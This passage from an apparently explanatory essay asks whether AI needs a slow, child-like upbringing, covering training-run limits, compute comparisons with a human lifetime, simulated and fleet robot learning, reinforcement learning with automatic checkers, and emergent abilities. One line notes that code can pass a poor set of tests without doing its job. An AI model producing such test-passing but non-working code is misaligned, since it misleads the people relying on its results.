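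Some newer training methods seem to tolerate even larger batches. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a model on 10.4 billion tokens with batch sizes from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The best loss at each batch size differed by at most 0.004, although the largest batch needed about 5,000 steps and the smallest about 40,000. The paper concluded that all these batches were below the critical size, which the rule from Zhang and colleagues would have put at about 1.2 million tokens.

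Trinity Large went further beyond the rule, which gives 38 million tokens per batch for 17 trillion tokens of training. Arcee used up to 134 million. Sirovatka and colleagues chose Muon, a method of updating the weights, partly because it allows a larger critical batch. The rule also comes from much smaller runs and may not hold at this scale, and Arcee may have accepted some waste to keep all its processors busy. Researchers know even less about which batch size produces the best finished model. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) attributes this to the very high cost of the experiments.

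### The shortest possible run

Arcee could have finished sooner with more processors. At the end of the run, each of its 2,048 processors handled eight sequences per step. With eight times as many processors, each could have handled one sequence per step, and the run would have taken about four days at the same efficiency.

To go faster still, engineers have to divide the work on a single sequence. They can split each layer between processors or put different layers on different processors. In a model like Trinity Large, they can also put the specialised sub-networks, called experts, on different processors. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that a batch still can't start until the previous one has updated the weights, and a layer can't start until the previous layer has finished.

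Trinity Large has 60 layers. Each training step passes through all of them once to make predictions and once in reverse to find the gradient. Over 139,000 steps, that makes about 17 million layer calculations, which must happen one after another. The actual run allowed about 0.17 seconds for each. If engineers could get this down to a thousandth of a second, the whole run would take under five hours. But they would need a vast number of processors, and each would do so little arithmetic that it would spend most of its time waiting for data.

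Waiting becomes a serious problem when companies train much larger models in the same time. A larger model usually has more layers and learns from more text. If the batch size can't grow fast enough to absorb the extra text, the number of steps rises too, and each layer calculation has to happen in a shorter time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that in a three-month run with 2024 technology, processors would start to stand idle for much of the time above about 10²⁸ operations (single additions or multiplications). Faster connections could raise that limit to about 10³⁰. A run of more than about 10³¹ would be impossible in three months, however many processors a company bought. If training runs kept growing at the 2024 rate of about 4.2 times a year, developers would reach the first limit in three years and the last in seven.

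These estimates depend heavily on the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph discuss one theory in which it grows only with the sixth root of the computation, so a run with a million times as much computation could use batches only ten times as large. They conclude that better connections would raise the limits by no more than about a hundredfold. They warn that going further would require larger batches or networks with fewer, wider layers, both of which may be hard to achieve.

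These limits matter more for giant future runs than for how long pretraining takes today. Apertus 70B used the most computation of the three open models in the table, and its 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations are about a 1,500th of the amount at which the first limit begins to matter. The need for successive steps would eventually slow a takeoff that depended on ever larger training runs, but it would hardly affect one that depended on getting more out of runs of the present size.

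### A lifetime of computation

Childhood may take so long because a brain has an enormous amount of computing to do. Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated that amount in her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", which tried to forecast AI from comparisons with biology. She assumed that a brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person of about thirty has lived for a billion (10⁹) seconds, which gives 10²⁴ operations from birth to adulthood.

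Using the equations of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, one can estimate the same quantity for a language model. Training takes about six operations for each token and each weight that the model uses on it. For Trinity Large this is

6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴.

| Learner | Operations | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Person to about age 30 (Cotra) | 10²⁴ | 30 years |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 44.5 days |
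| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 33 days |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | About 90 days |

A small company can thus do about as much computation in a month as Cotra estimated for a person's first three decades. By 2024, the biggest developers had gone far beyond this. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe 10²⁸ operations as a hundred times the largest training run up to then, which puts that run at about 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred times Cotra's estimate.

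The comparison is very rough. Nobody knows how many operations a computer would need to do the work of a brain, and the figure could plausibly be a hundred times higher or lower than Cotra's. Even if it were a hundred times higher, the largest training run of 2024 would have used as much computation as one upbringing. An operation on a chip may also achieve less than its equivalent in a brain, which starts life with structures that evolution produced. None of the three open models has all the abilities of a thirty-year-old, so using the same amount of computation evidently doesn't ensure the same results. But a lack of computing power can't be why a machine would need twenty years.

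### Which premises pretraining escaped

Pretraining depends entirely on the learning premise. No engineer at Arcee wrote rules for French verbs or organic chemistry. Pretraining also has some of the properties that Weng and colleagues attributed only to developmental programs. Predicting the next token isn't specific to one task, the programmers don't need to know what people will later ask the model to do, and the network forms its own representation of its material. But pretraining falls short in online learning. After training, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again, while a child learns from every conversation.

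Developers have mostly abandoned the idea that a teacher has to put the lessons in order. Arcee's team even tried to remove accidental order. Its program filled each batch by reading documents one after another, so a long document could dominate several batches in a row. Before the last phase of training, the team added a store of thousands of partly read documents, from which the program took pieces at random. The variation in loss from step to step then fell by more than half, although a change in the data at the same time may have contributed. The program still read the pieces of each document in order.

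Pretraining still follows a loose curriculum. Sirovatka and colleagues divided their data into three phases, in the ratio 13 to 4 to 3, and included more code, mathematics and science in the later ones. Ettinger and colleagues also saved specialised material for the end. But the early phases contained mathematics too, and the teams ordered the data this way to improve the finished model. They didn't claim that it would otherwise be unable to learn the harder subjects.

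The interaction premise holds up least well, because Trinity Large did nothing to bring about the text it learned from. People had carried out the experiments, conversations and repairs, and the model learned from their accounts. Weng and colleagues had specifically rejected machines that people "spoon-feed" with edited data, and Arcee's data were more heavily edited than anything they had in mind. Other models produced more than 8 trillion of the tokens, mostly by rewriting existing documents, for instance turning a web page into questions and answers.

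After pretraining, Arcee also trained Trinity Large on records of actions. It had AI systems work on programming tasks and recorded their edits, tool use and test results. Trinity Large learned from these records how to change a program, run it and respond to what happened, much as SAIL's program learned from recorded corridor lessons.

Nothing here contradicts the pace premise, but it doesn't hold back a learner that uses recordings.

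### Billions of childhoods

A defender of slow development can reply that pretraining only hides the slow part. Everyone who wrote a page of Trinity Large's training data had first spent years learning to see, handle things, talk and read. A mechanic who describes how a loose belt sounds has listened to engines for years. If a productive writer manages a thousand words a day, ten trillion words would take about 27 million years to write, not counting the writers' childhoods. On this view, all four premises are true of humanity as a whole. People acquired their knowledge from experience, in order, by acting in the world and at the world's pace, and language models were then trained on the results.

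This reply is correct about where the knowledge came from. Pretraining doesn't show that a mind could have arisen without anybody developing slowly, and a language model in a world without writing would have nothing to learn from. The reply also explains why the success of language models is such weak evidence about robots, which have no comparable record of touch to learn from.

However, people inherit knowledge too. A schoolchild can learn Newton's laws in a few weeks without repeating Newton's work, yet still needs about twenty years to become an engineer. So inherited knowledge alone can't explain why a model finishes pretraining in a month. The model is so much faster because it can take in 16,384 passages at once, while a child hears one conversation at a time.

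The slow-development argument was meant to show that a machine would need a long and visible upbringing. The fact that slow learning once happened, whether in humans or in an earlier machine, isn't enough to show that. Human experience took thousands of years to accumulate, but the next model can use it without waiting for it to accumulate again, just as it could use the experience of a robot that people had already raised.

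New models don't even have to start from nothing. Xu and colleagues built Apertus 1.5 by training the existing Apertus models further. The larger one had learned from 15 trillion tokens and needed only 2 trillion more to take in images and sound as well as text. This worked because they kept the same architecture. A substantially different network would probably have to start again with random weights, as Loosemore and Goertzel feared for minds with new mechanisms of thought. But training it would take weeks or months, so progress would no longer be held to a human timescale even if every generation had to learn everything from the beginning.

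Pretraining on human writing makes one kind of sudden jump less likely. Language models train on this writing while they are still learning to understand it, and each new generation trains on much of the same material, so little remains of the content overhang that Bostrom described.

### Is human knowledge a ceiling?

Perhaps a model that learns only from what people have written can never know more than they do. The training objective gives this idea some support, because a model reduces its loss by predicting what an author will write, including the author's mistakes. If most people give the same wrong answer to a riddle, a model gets a lower loss by predicting that answer than by predicting the right one. Later training can change which answer the model gives, but pretraining alone doesn't reward it for correcting people's mistakes.

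Yet no single author knows what all of them know together. Suppose a chemist has shown that a compound thins the blood, and a doctor has shown that thinner blood relieves a disease, but neither has read the other's paper. A learner that has read both could suggest the treatment before any human does. With 97,000 years of reading, a model has far more chances to make such connections than any person. It may still miss them, because learning two facts doesn't guarantee that it will connect them.

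Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. An astronomer can copy the time of an eclipse from a table, but a model that hasn't seen the table has to calculate the time. A scientist writing a laboratory report has already seen the result, while the model has to predict it from the description of the method. To do this well across many reports, the model would have to learn something about how the world works. Its understanding could in principle go beyond that of the scientists, since the training objective doesn't limit it to their level. How far actual models get depends on their size and training.

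Pretraining is limited by what people have recorded and what a learner can infer from it. If no experiment has distinguished between two theories and no argument rules either out, further reading won't reveal which one is true. Rewriting the text doesn't help either. Arcee's 8 trillion synthetic tokens presented existing material in forms that were easier to learn from, but turning a web page into questions and answers adds no new observations. Nor can reading or rewriting supply skills that people have never managed to put into words.

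Once a model has learned what it can from existing records, additional knowledge about the world has to come from people or machines acting in it. People will keep writing, but to double a stock of ten trillion words, they would have to write ten trillion more at human speed. A machine can also produce new records by writing and running programs, or by reinforcement learning (RL), in which it tries actions and receives rewards for the results. It then has to wait for the consequences of its actions, as SAIL did, though it may be able to try many thousands of things at the same time.

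## Interaction in parallel: simulators, robot fleets and software environments

According to the pace premise, the world sets how long a machine must wait for the results of its actions. Developers have nevertheless gathered this kind of experience faster than one robot could by running thousands of copies of the learner in a simulated world, combining the experience of many real bodies, or giving the machine work that takes place entirely inside a computer. In the earlier equation for the length of an upbringing, *T* = *E* / (*n* × *s*), these methods raise *n*, the number of learners, or *s*, the speed of their interaction.

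### Practice in a simulator

OpenAI gave an early demonstration of how much experience a simulator can supply. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, Farhi and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that learned the team computer game Dota 2 by playing against itself and later beat the world champions, OG. OpenAI estimated that the program gathered tens of thousands of years of play in about ten months. It trained in the same game it was built to play, so it didn't have to transfer its skills from a simulator to the real world.

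A robot hand is harder to train this way. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained networks only in simulation, then used them to control a real five-fingered hand. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, so the networks only had to learn to turn them without dropping the cube. Even so, OpenAI estimated that this one skill took more than ten thousand years of simulated practice. A person can learn it in an afternoon, but the networks could practise in thousands of simulations at once.

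Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught a four-legged robot called ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and rough ground by simulating 4,096 copies of it on a single graphics processor. Fifty times a second, the control network received each robot's joint positions, its speed and 108 measurements of the ground around it, and set a target position for every joint. The simulator computed the resulting motion, and the program then calculated a reward, which was higher if the robot moved at the commanded speed and lower if it jerked or hit something with its knees.

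After 24 of these steps, or about half a second, the program adjusted the network using the experience of all 4,096 robots. It repeated this 1,500 times. Each robot therefore lived through

24 × 1,500 / 50 = 720 seconds,

which is 12 minutes. Together the robots gathered about 34 days of experience, and the whole run took less than 20 minutes. The simulation of each robot was not especially fast. If the run took the full 20 minutes, *s* was only 0.6, slower than real life, and the entire gain came from *n*.

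When Rudin and colleagues added robots but kept the amount of data per update the same, each robot contributed a shorter stretch of experience. Beyond a certain number of robots, the results got sharply worse, because a stretch lasting only a fraction of a second may end before a bad step leads to a fall. The best compromise was between 2,048 and 4,096 robots.

Rudin and colleagues also found it essential to start the robots on easy ground. A robot that walked off the edge of its patch of terrain moved on to a harder one, with higher steps or a steeper slope, and a robot that covered less than half the required distance moved back to an easier one. This supports the order premise better than most of the experiments with language models do, as one might expect when a learner has to find the right action by trial and error. But the robots went through the whole sequence in minutes.

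A network that walks well in a simulator may have learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes. To prevent this, engineers vary the simulated world at random. Rudin and colleagues changed the ground friction from robot to robot, added errors to the sensor readings and pushed the robots every ten seconds. A network that copes with all these variations has a good chance of coping with a real floor that falls within their range. Akkaya and colleagues automated the process with a program that made the simulated worlds more varied and difficult as the robot hand improved. Their networks also had a memory and showed signs of adjusting to the conditions they met during use.

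The real ANYmal climbed up and down stairs using what it had learned in the simulator, but less reliably than its simulated copies. The map of the ground it built from laser measurements was much less accurate than the perfect information in the simulator. The researchers had to limit its speed to 0.6 metres a second. They had also needed the real robot to make the simulator realistic, because they based the simulated sensor errors on measurements from it. Simulation thus reduces a project's need for real-time experience but does not remove it.

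Learning on a real robot isn't always slow, either. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues taught a small four-legged robot called Minitaur to walk in a modest number of trials, without a simulator. They warned, however, that extensive trial and error can damage a legged robot. Simulation avoids this risk, and even a million simulated falls cost only the electricity to run them.

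Simulation works much less well for handling objects. The robotics executive Brian Machado told Understanding AI (2026), an online newsletter, that dancing is comparatively simple because "the floor doesn't do anything". A bag of crisps changes shape depending on how a robot grips it. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, explains in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that friction depends on surface details too small to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

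Simulators have improved since he wrote this. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), an article by the chip company NVIDIA, describes new software that models cables, cloth and the way a strawberry gives under a robot's grip. One company uses it to train a robot arm to swap network cables. The article doesn't give a success rate for that job, and NVIDIA sells the processors that run such simulations. Still, if engineers can simulate soft objects accurately enough, robots will be able to practise handling them in thousands of simulations at once, just as they now practise walking.

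### Many bodies, one model

Where no simulator is good enough, developers can collect experience from many real robots at once. In 2016, Sergey Levine and his colleagues at Google had up to 14 robot arms try to pick objects out of bins. Over about two months the arms made more than 800,000 attempts, and a single network learned from all of them. But 14 arms can learn at most 14 times as fast as one, and real arms are expensive and wear out.

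In 2025 and 2026 several companies applied the same idea on a much larger scale with robot foundation models, which developers first train on a broad collection of movements and then adapt to particular robots and tasks. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics (2025) added robot actions to a model that had already learned from text and images. The American start-up Generalist instead collected movement data, and in April 2026 it announced GEN-1, a model trained on over half a million hours of physical activity. That is nearly seventy times the number of hours a child spends awake before its second birthday.

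None of GEN-1's pretraining data came from robots. People wore recording devices or held instrumented grippers while they did ordinary activities in homes, warehouses and factories. This makes the data much easier to collect. If a thousand people each record ten hours a week, they produce half a million hours in less than a year. The pace premise doesn't apply to these models, largely because the interaction premise doesn't apply either. They learn most of what they know from people's movements and need only a little practice controlling a robot.

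According to Generalist, GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each new task, such as folding boxes or servicing robot vacuum cleaners, and then succeeded 99% of the time on average. Its predecessor succeeded 64% of the time, and a network without pretraining 19%. In August, the company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that the new model could try a task immediately after watching one recorded demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten simple tasks.

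Chinese and American competitors reported similar gains. Xiaomi (2026) trained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, then on a smaller collection that included more than 7,200 hours from real robots. ETV Bharat's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) gives the system's success rates on four jobs, including packing phones and loading laundry.

| Model | Experience in pretraining | Additional data for each task | Average success |
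|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 (Generalist) | Over 500,000 hours from wearable devices | About 1 hour | 99% |
| GEN-1.5 (Generalist) | More than eight months of continuous training on such data | 1 demonstration | 59% |
| | | 5 minutes | 83% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (ETV Bharat) | 100,000 hours from handheld grippers | Under 10 hours | 75% |
| | | About 40 hours | 85% |
| GR00T 2 (Docca) | Robot and human data, including 100,000 hours of human video | 1 demonstration | 71% |
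| | | 5 demonstrations | 95% |

The success rates can't be compared across companies, because each company chose its own tasks and ran its own tests. Some of the tests also seem to have been small. Xiaomi's scores for individual jobs are all multiples of ten, and its score for refilling a printer fell from 70% to 60% when the robot had more demonstrations to learn from. Generalist says it hasn't reached 99% on every task it has tried, and describes the tasks for GEN-1.5 as simple and short.

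The trend within each company is more informative. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* had already reported that robots did better on new tasks when their model was pretrained on more data, even with the same amount of practice on the task itself. Dyna Robotics (2026) claims the same for its model DYNA-2, which learned from over a million hours of first-person video recorded by people. In precise manufacturing jobs, more pretraining alone raised its success rate from 20% to between 80% and 90%. Press releases are weak evidence for particular figures, but several rivals have now found independently that the experience of many bodies reduces how much a new robot has to learn for itself.

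The earlier calculation with a thousand robots assumed that one mind can learn from the experience of different bodies. The start-up Physical Intelligence trained its model π0.7 on recordings from many kinds of robot, from people and from robots acting on their own. Simply mixing the recordings gave poor results, but the model learned much better when each one came with varied additional information about what it showed. The paper *π0.7* (2026) reports tests on several types of robot, including tasks that required the model to combine skills in new ways. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the researchers speak only of early signs of this ability.

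### Attempts inside a computer

Some work, such as programming, has no physical part. A program that fails its tests damages nothing, and a language model can make a thousand attempts at the same program at once. Developers use this in reinforcement learning, usually after pretraining. The model attempts a problem, a checker automatically scores the answer, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to good scores.

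In one common method the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the training program compares them with one another. It gives each attempt an advantage,

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation,

where *r* is the attempt's reward. Suppose that 4 out of 16 attempts are correct, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the program makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the others less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem.

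The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way and published the details in 2025. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The American mathematics competition AIME allows an average of 12 minutes per problem. At that pace, a person working without a break would need around 120 years to make as many attempts. DeepSeek's 512 processors took a little over eight days. The model's score on AIME problems rose from about 16% to above 70%.

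If all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is the order premise again, since the model must already be able to solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably. But parallel attempts make the requirement less strict. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

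1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 1%, a system has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts and is almost certain to do so in a thousand. A child who gets something right only once in a thousand tries will probably give up before succeeding.

The interaction premise applies to this kind of learning, but the pace premise hardly does. R1-Zero learned from its own attempts, which nobody could have recorded beforehand because they changed as the model improved. But it interacted with an answer checker, which can respond as fast as a computer runs. Weng and colleagues assumed that a learner would act in physical spaces such as rooms and corridors.

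The method depends on a reliable way to check the result. Code can pass a poor set of tests without doing its job, and no program can decide whether an essay is wise. Developers can have another model judge the essay or play an angry customer, and such conversations run faster than real ones. But this teaches the learner how a model reacts, which may differ from how people react, just as simulated friction may differ from real friction.

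### A gap of 100,000 years

Goldberg compared the training data available for robots and language models in 2025. He calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images that developers use to train large models. A robot needs recordings that combine video with the commands that moved the robot's motors, and the largest such collection he knew of amounted to about one year. He concluded that, at the current rate, it would take 100,000 years for a robot to have as much data as ChatGPT.

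Goldberg meant this to show the size of the problem rather than to forecast, and he expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually. More robots would collect data faster, and 100,000 of them working day and night would record 100,000 years of it in one year. The gap therefore depends more on *n*, the number of bodies, than on *s*, the pace of the world. It is also not known whether a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. An hour of reading and an hour of folding towels contain very different amounts of information, and a robot model can also start with what a language model has learned from text.

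The number of hours has grown quickly since then. At 24 hours a day, Generalist's half a million hours equal 57 years and Dyna's million hours equal 114. Goldberg would not count all of this as robot data. He doubts that video can replace robot data, because recovering exact three-dimensional movements from a flat picture is extremely difficult. He estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, a third of the gap, but considers most of its information about hand movements too imprecise to learn from. DYNA-2's results suggest that he was too pessimistic about video, although Dyna still had to adapt the model with a few hours of local training.

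Goldberg's solution is to put robots to work before they are general-purpose. Engineers can combine learning with conventional methods to make a robot good enough for one job, and the robot then collects data while it earns money. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. That is about five and a half robot-years per year, so closing the gap would take a far larger fleet. The data must also be varied, because even a million hours of sorting packages would not teach a robot to cook.

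Robot makers thus have a circular problem that language model developers did not have. They need many robots to get the data, but customers won't buy many robots until the robots are useful. People with recording devices could collect the data instead, because people already do useful work.

### Missing touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks that companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argued that machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text because engineers had already spent decades learning how to capture them. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound wave a listener needs to understand speech. But nobody has an established way to record, store and play back what a hand feels.

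Brooks then argues that hands depend on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure in its hairless skin, about a thousand of them in each fingertip. In a pair of films from a Swedish laboratory, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After researchers numb her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. If Brooks is right, no amount of film can teach a robot the part of a skill that depends on touch, because film doesn't record it. He called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoid robots to do manual work as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades.

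Brooks referred to fifteen dexterity tests for humanoid robots that his colleague Benjie Holson had proposed that September. The tests included opening doors, peeling an orange and making a peanut butter sandwich, and an eight-year-old could pass all of them. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done ten of the fifteen. Holson was impressed, but Understanding AI reports that the robots succeeded in only 52% of their attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, the company recorded 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data.

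This reply shows that robots can learn more without a good sense of touch than Brooks's argument suggests. But their slowness is roughly what we would expect from hands that feel little. The woman with numb fingertips also lit her match, slowly and after many failures, even though she had learned the skill with full sensation. Holson published a harder set of tasks in January 2026, including hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of them.

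GEN-1's 99% success rate is a stronger reply to Brooks for the tasks it covers. The model can fold a box in about 12 seconds, nearly three times as fast as earlier models. Generalist partly credits its recording devices, because people using them move faster and more fluidly than people operating a robot by remote control. But folding a box may depend less on touch than lighting a match does. Choosing jobs that suit a gripper makes business sense, but success at those jobs doesn't refute Brooks.

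Brooks's objection gives little support to the idea that robots can learn no faster than real time. He describes an experiment at MIT in which a person wears a device with a robot hand attached, and touch sensors on the hand record what it meets as the person moves it. If engineers built good touch sensors, a thousand people could wear them and record a thousand hours of touch per hour. He predicts a long period of research before anyone collects the right data. Progress would be slow during that period but might be fast afterwards.

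### Learning after release

SAIL stored a new lesson as soon as its teacher pushed it. Most language models and robot models can't do this, because developers fix their weights before releasing them. One reason is that training a model on a new task alone may damage its earlier skills, which depend on the same weights. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. Rudin and colleagues guarded against it by sending robots that had finished the hardest terrain back to a random level. A company can do something similar by mixing old material into new training, but this makes each update more expensive.

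Companies also have practical reasons not to update a model's weights after every conversation. They test a particular set of weights for errors and dangerous behaviour, and these tests would mean little if the weights then kept changing. Users could also deliberately teach a model harmful things through such updates. And one set of weights can serve thousands of people on the same processors, whereas a separately trained model for each person would need far more memory.

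By late 2026 developers had several partial substitutes for continual learning, which is learning during use without losing what was learned before. The simplest is to put new information into the model's context, the material it can refer to while it works. GEN-1.5 learns from a demonstration this way, but it has only 30 seconds of context, and it loses the lesson once the demonstration is no longer in it. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence gave its models a longer memory for tasks that last more than ten minutes. According to Understanding AI, the company's robots can look back up to 15 minutes by turning what they have seen into text, whereas a child who learns to tie a shoelace remembers how for life.

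Very small changes to the weights are a more promising substitute. GEN-1.5 reached 83% success on new tasks after ten updates using five minutes of data, and these updates changed its weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist interprets this as slightly rearranging knowledge the model already had. But Generalist measured success on each task separately, and each task moved the weights in a different direction. A robot that learned five hundred tasks one after another would have to combine these changes without forgetting the first task, which is the difficult part of continual learning. Physical Intelligence also has robots improve through their own practice, and reported in March that a few hours of practice could make them faster at precise tasks.

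Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, believes that such methods should replace the present approach. According to eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, he argued in August 2026 that the next leap in AI will come from agents that keep learning from the world they operate in, not from more human-made data. GEN-1.5, which appeared less than a day later, supports his view only in part, because its ability to learn from one demonstration comes from an enormous amount of human-made data.

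Companies can also let thousands of copies of an AI work, collect their experience and train the next version on it. This experience would differ from a childhood. Suppose a thousand copies of an office assistant each work for one day. Together they have almost three years of experience, but each has only a day, so no copy finds out on Friday what came of the advice it gave on Monday. Rudin and colleagues had the same problem on a small scale when their robots' stretches of experience became too short to include the fall that followed a bad step.

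The copies also start out identical, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and a thousand copies have less varied days than a thousand people do. A child has one continuous life. It chooses today's games because of what happened in yesterday's, and the people around it remember what it already knows. But a child learns very little from other children's accidents, whereas if one robotaxi meets a horse on a motorway, every car in the fleet can benefit from that encounter through the next version of the software. Pooled experience therefore prepares a system very well for rare, brief events but poorly for looking after something for years.

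### Results that take months

Agility Robotics makes humanoid robots for warehouses. Some of its robots in the field suddenly began to fall over when they crouched, but worked perfectly once someone stood them up again. The company's chief technology officer told Understanding AI that a circuit board in the leg had been bending a little over time, until crouching pulled a cable loose. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps. A simulator could not have predicted it, because nobody knew that the board would bend.

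More robots would have made it likelier that Agility would notice the fault, but they would not have made any one board wear out sooner. The same is true of any task in which the learner has to see a result before it can decide what to try next. If it needs *K* rounds of this, and the world takes a time *τ* to produce each result, then learning takes at least

*T* = *K* × *τ*,

however many copies take part. This is the counterpart of the minimum number of steps in pretraining, except that there a step takes seconds.

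| Result the learner waits for | Waiting time *τ* | 10 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a program passes its tests | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 17 hours |
| Whether a new crop yields more | 4 months | 3 years | 330 years |
| Whether a joint wears out in normal use | 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 years |

Current reinforcement learning methods need many rounds. ANYmal's simulated training took 1,500, and R1-Zero's took 10,400. At one round per harvest, a machine would need thousands of years to learn farming this way. Human farmers manage with a few dozen harvests because they reason about each one, ask their neighbours and build on what earlier generations learned. A language model can do some of this too, so it doesn't have to learn farming by trial and error alone. It can also learn from records of past harvests without waiting for new ones.

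Engineers can also shorten the wait by running a joint day and night or heating it so that it wears faster, and plant breeders can do so by predicting yield from a seedling's genes. These methods work only to the extent that the early result matches the eventual one, and someone has to wait for the eventual result at least once to check that it does. A machine could also start a thousand different experiments on the same day. That helps if one of them is the right one, but not if nobody would think of the right one before seeing the first results.

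The pace premise mostly doesn't apply to mathematics, most programming and games, because a computer can supply the results. The same is true of walking, because simulators are accurate enough. The premise partly applies to handling objects, since robots still need some practice in the real world. But the lack of robot bodies, touch sensors and good simulations limits progress more than the time it takes to pick something up, and money can buy all three.

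The premise still holds for abilities that a learner can acquire only by seeing the results of its own decisions over months or years, where no good records exist. Examples are running a new kind of company, keeping a new machine working for a decade, or finding out which of several untested treatments prevents a disease of old age. A system may know everything people have written about such work and still have to wait as long as they do for the first results.

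## How abruptly AI capabilities have arrived

AI systems have improved quickly at work that a computer can check. If the slow-development argument is right, these abilities should have grown visibly, in small steps over years. Training runs that last weeks don't settle whether this happened, because a month of training might produce a slightly better model or one with an ability that no earlier model had. Researchers can now compare the prediction with several years of test results, but they disagree about how to interpret them.

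### Emergent abilities

Early large language models seemed to acquire some abilities suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models doing no better than chance at a task until they reach a certain size, and then improving sharply. Multi-step reasoning is one example.

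In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied that these jumps might appear only because of how researchers score the answers. If a model has to write a ten-digit number and has the same independent chance *p* of getting each digit right, its chance of getting the whole number right is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance of getting the whole number right |
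|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

If each row is a new model, the number of correct digits rises steadily. Counting only perfect answers makes the first three models look useless and the later ones improve rapidly, even though the underlying skill grew smoothly. But a number with eight correct digits out of ten is no good for a bank transfer, so a jump that comes from the scoring may still be a jump in what people can do with the model.

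Later work found jumps that a smoother score doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some abilities appear once a model's pretraining loss falls below a threshold, whatever the model's size. It also criticizes one of the smooth measures that Schaeffer's group used, the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth. On four-option questions where each option is right equally often, a model that always gives option A 100% averages 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25% averages 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model scores twice as well, although neither model's answers depend on the question. A smooth curve can therefore hide the point at which a model starts to understand the task.

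*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that abilities arose sharply even when measured by the probability that models gave to the correct token, which can change by any amount. The paper attributes the smooth fall in overall loss to a model learning a great many separate skills. Each skill arrives abruptly but at a different time, so the sum looks like a smooth curve. The simple networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed behaved similarly when they learned to tell animals from plants and later birds from fish.

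Some jumps in capability involve no new learning. Language models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when people asked them to work step by step, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The models already had the ability, and people had found out how to use it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites researchers who explain most supposedly emergent abilities this way, as a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and the capacity to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. None of the four premises excludes such a jump, because even a machine that people had raised for twenty years might turn out to have an ability that nobody had tested for.

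In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the average loss of the company's models on text they had not trained on. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. Those steps are modest, yet GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, GPT-4 could make use of written reasoning, and Pachocki credits the latest models with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

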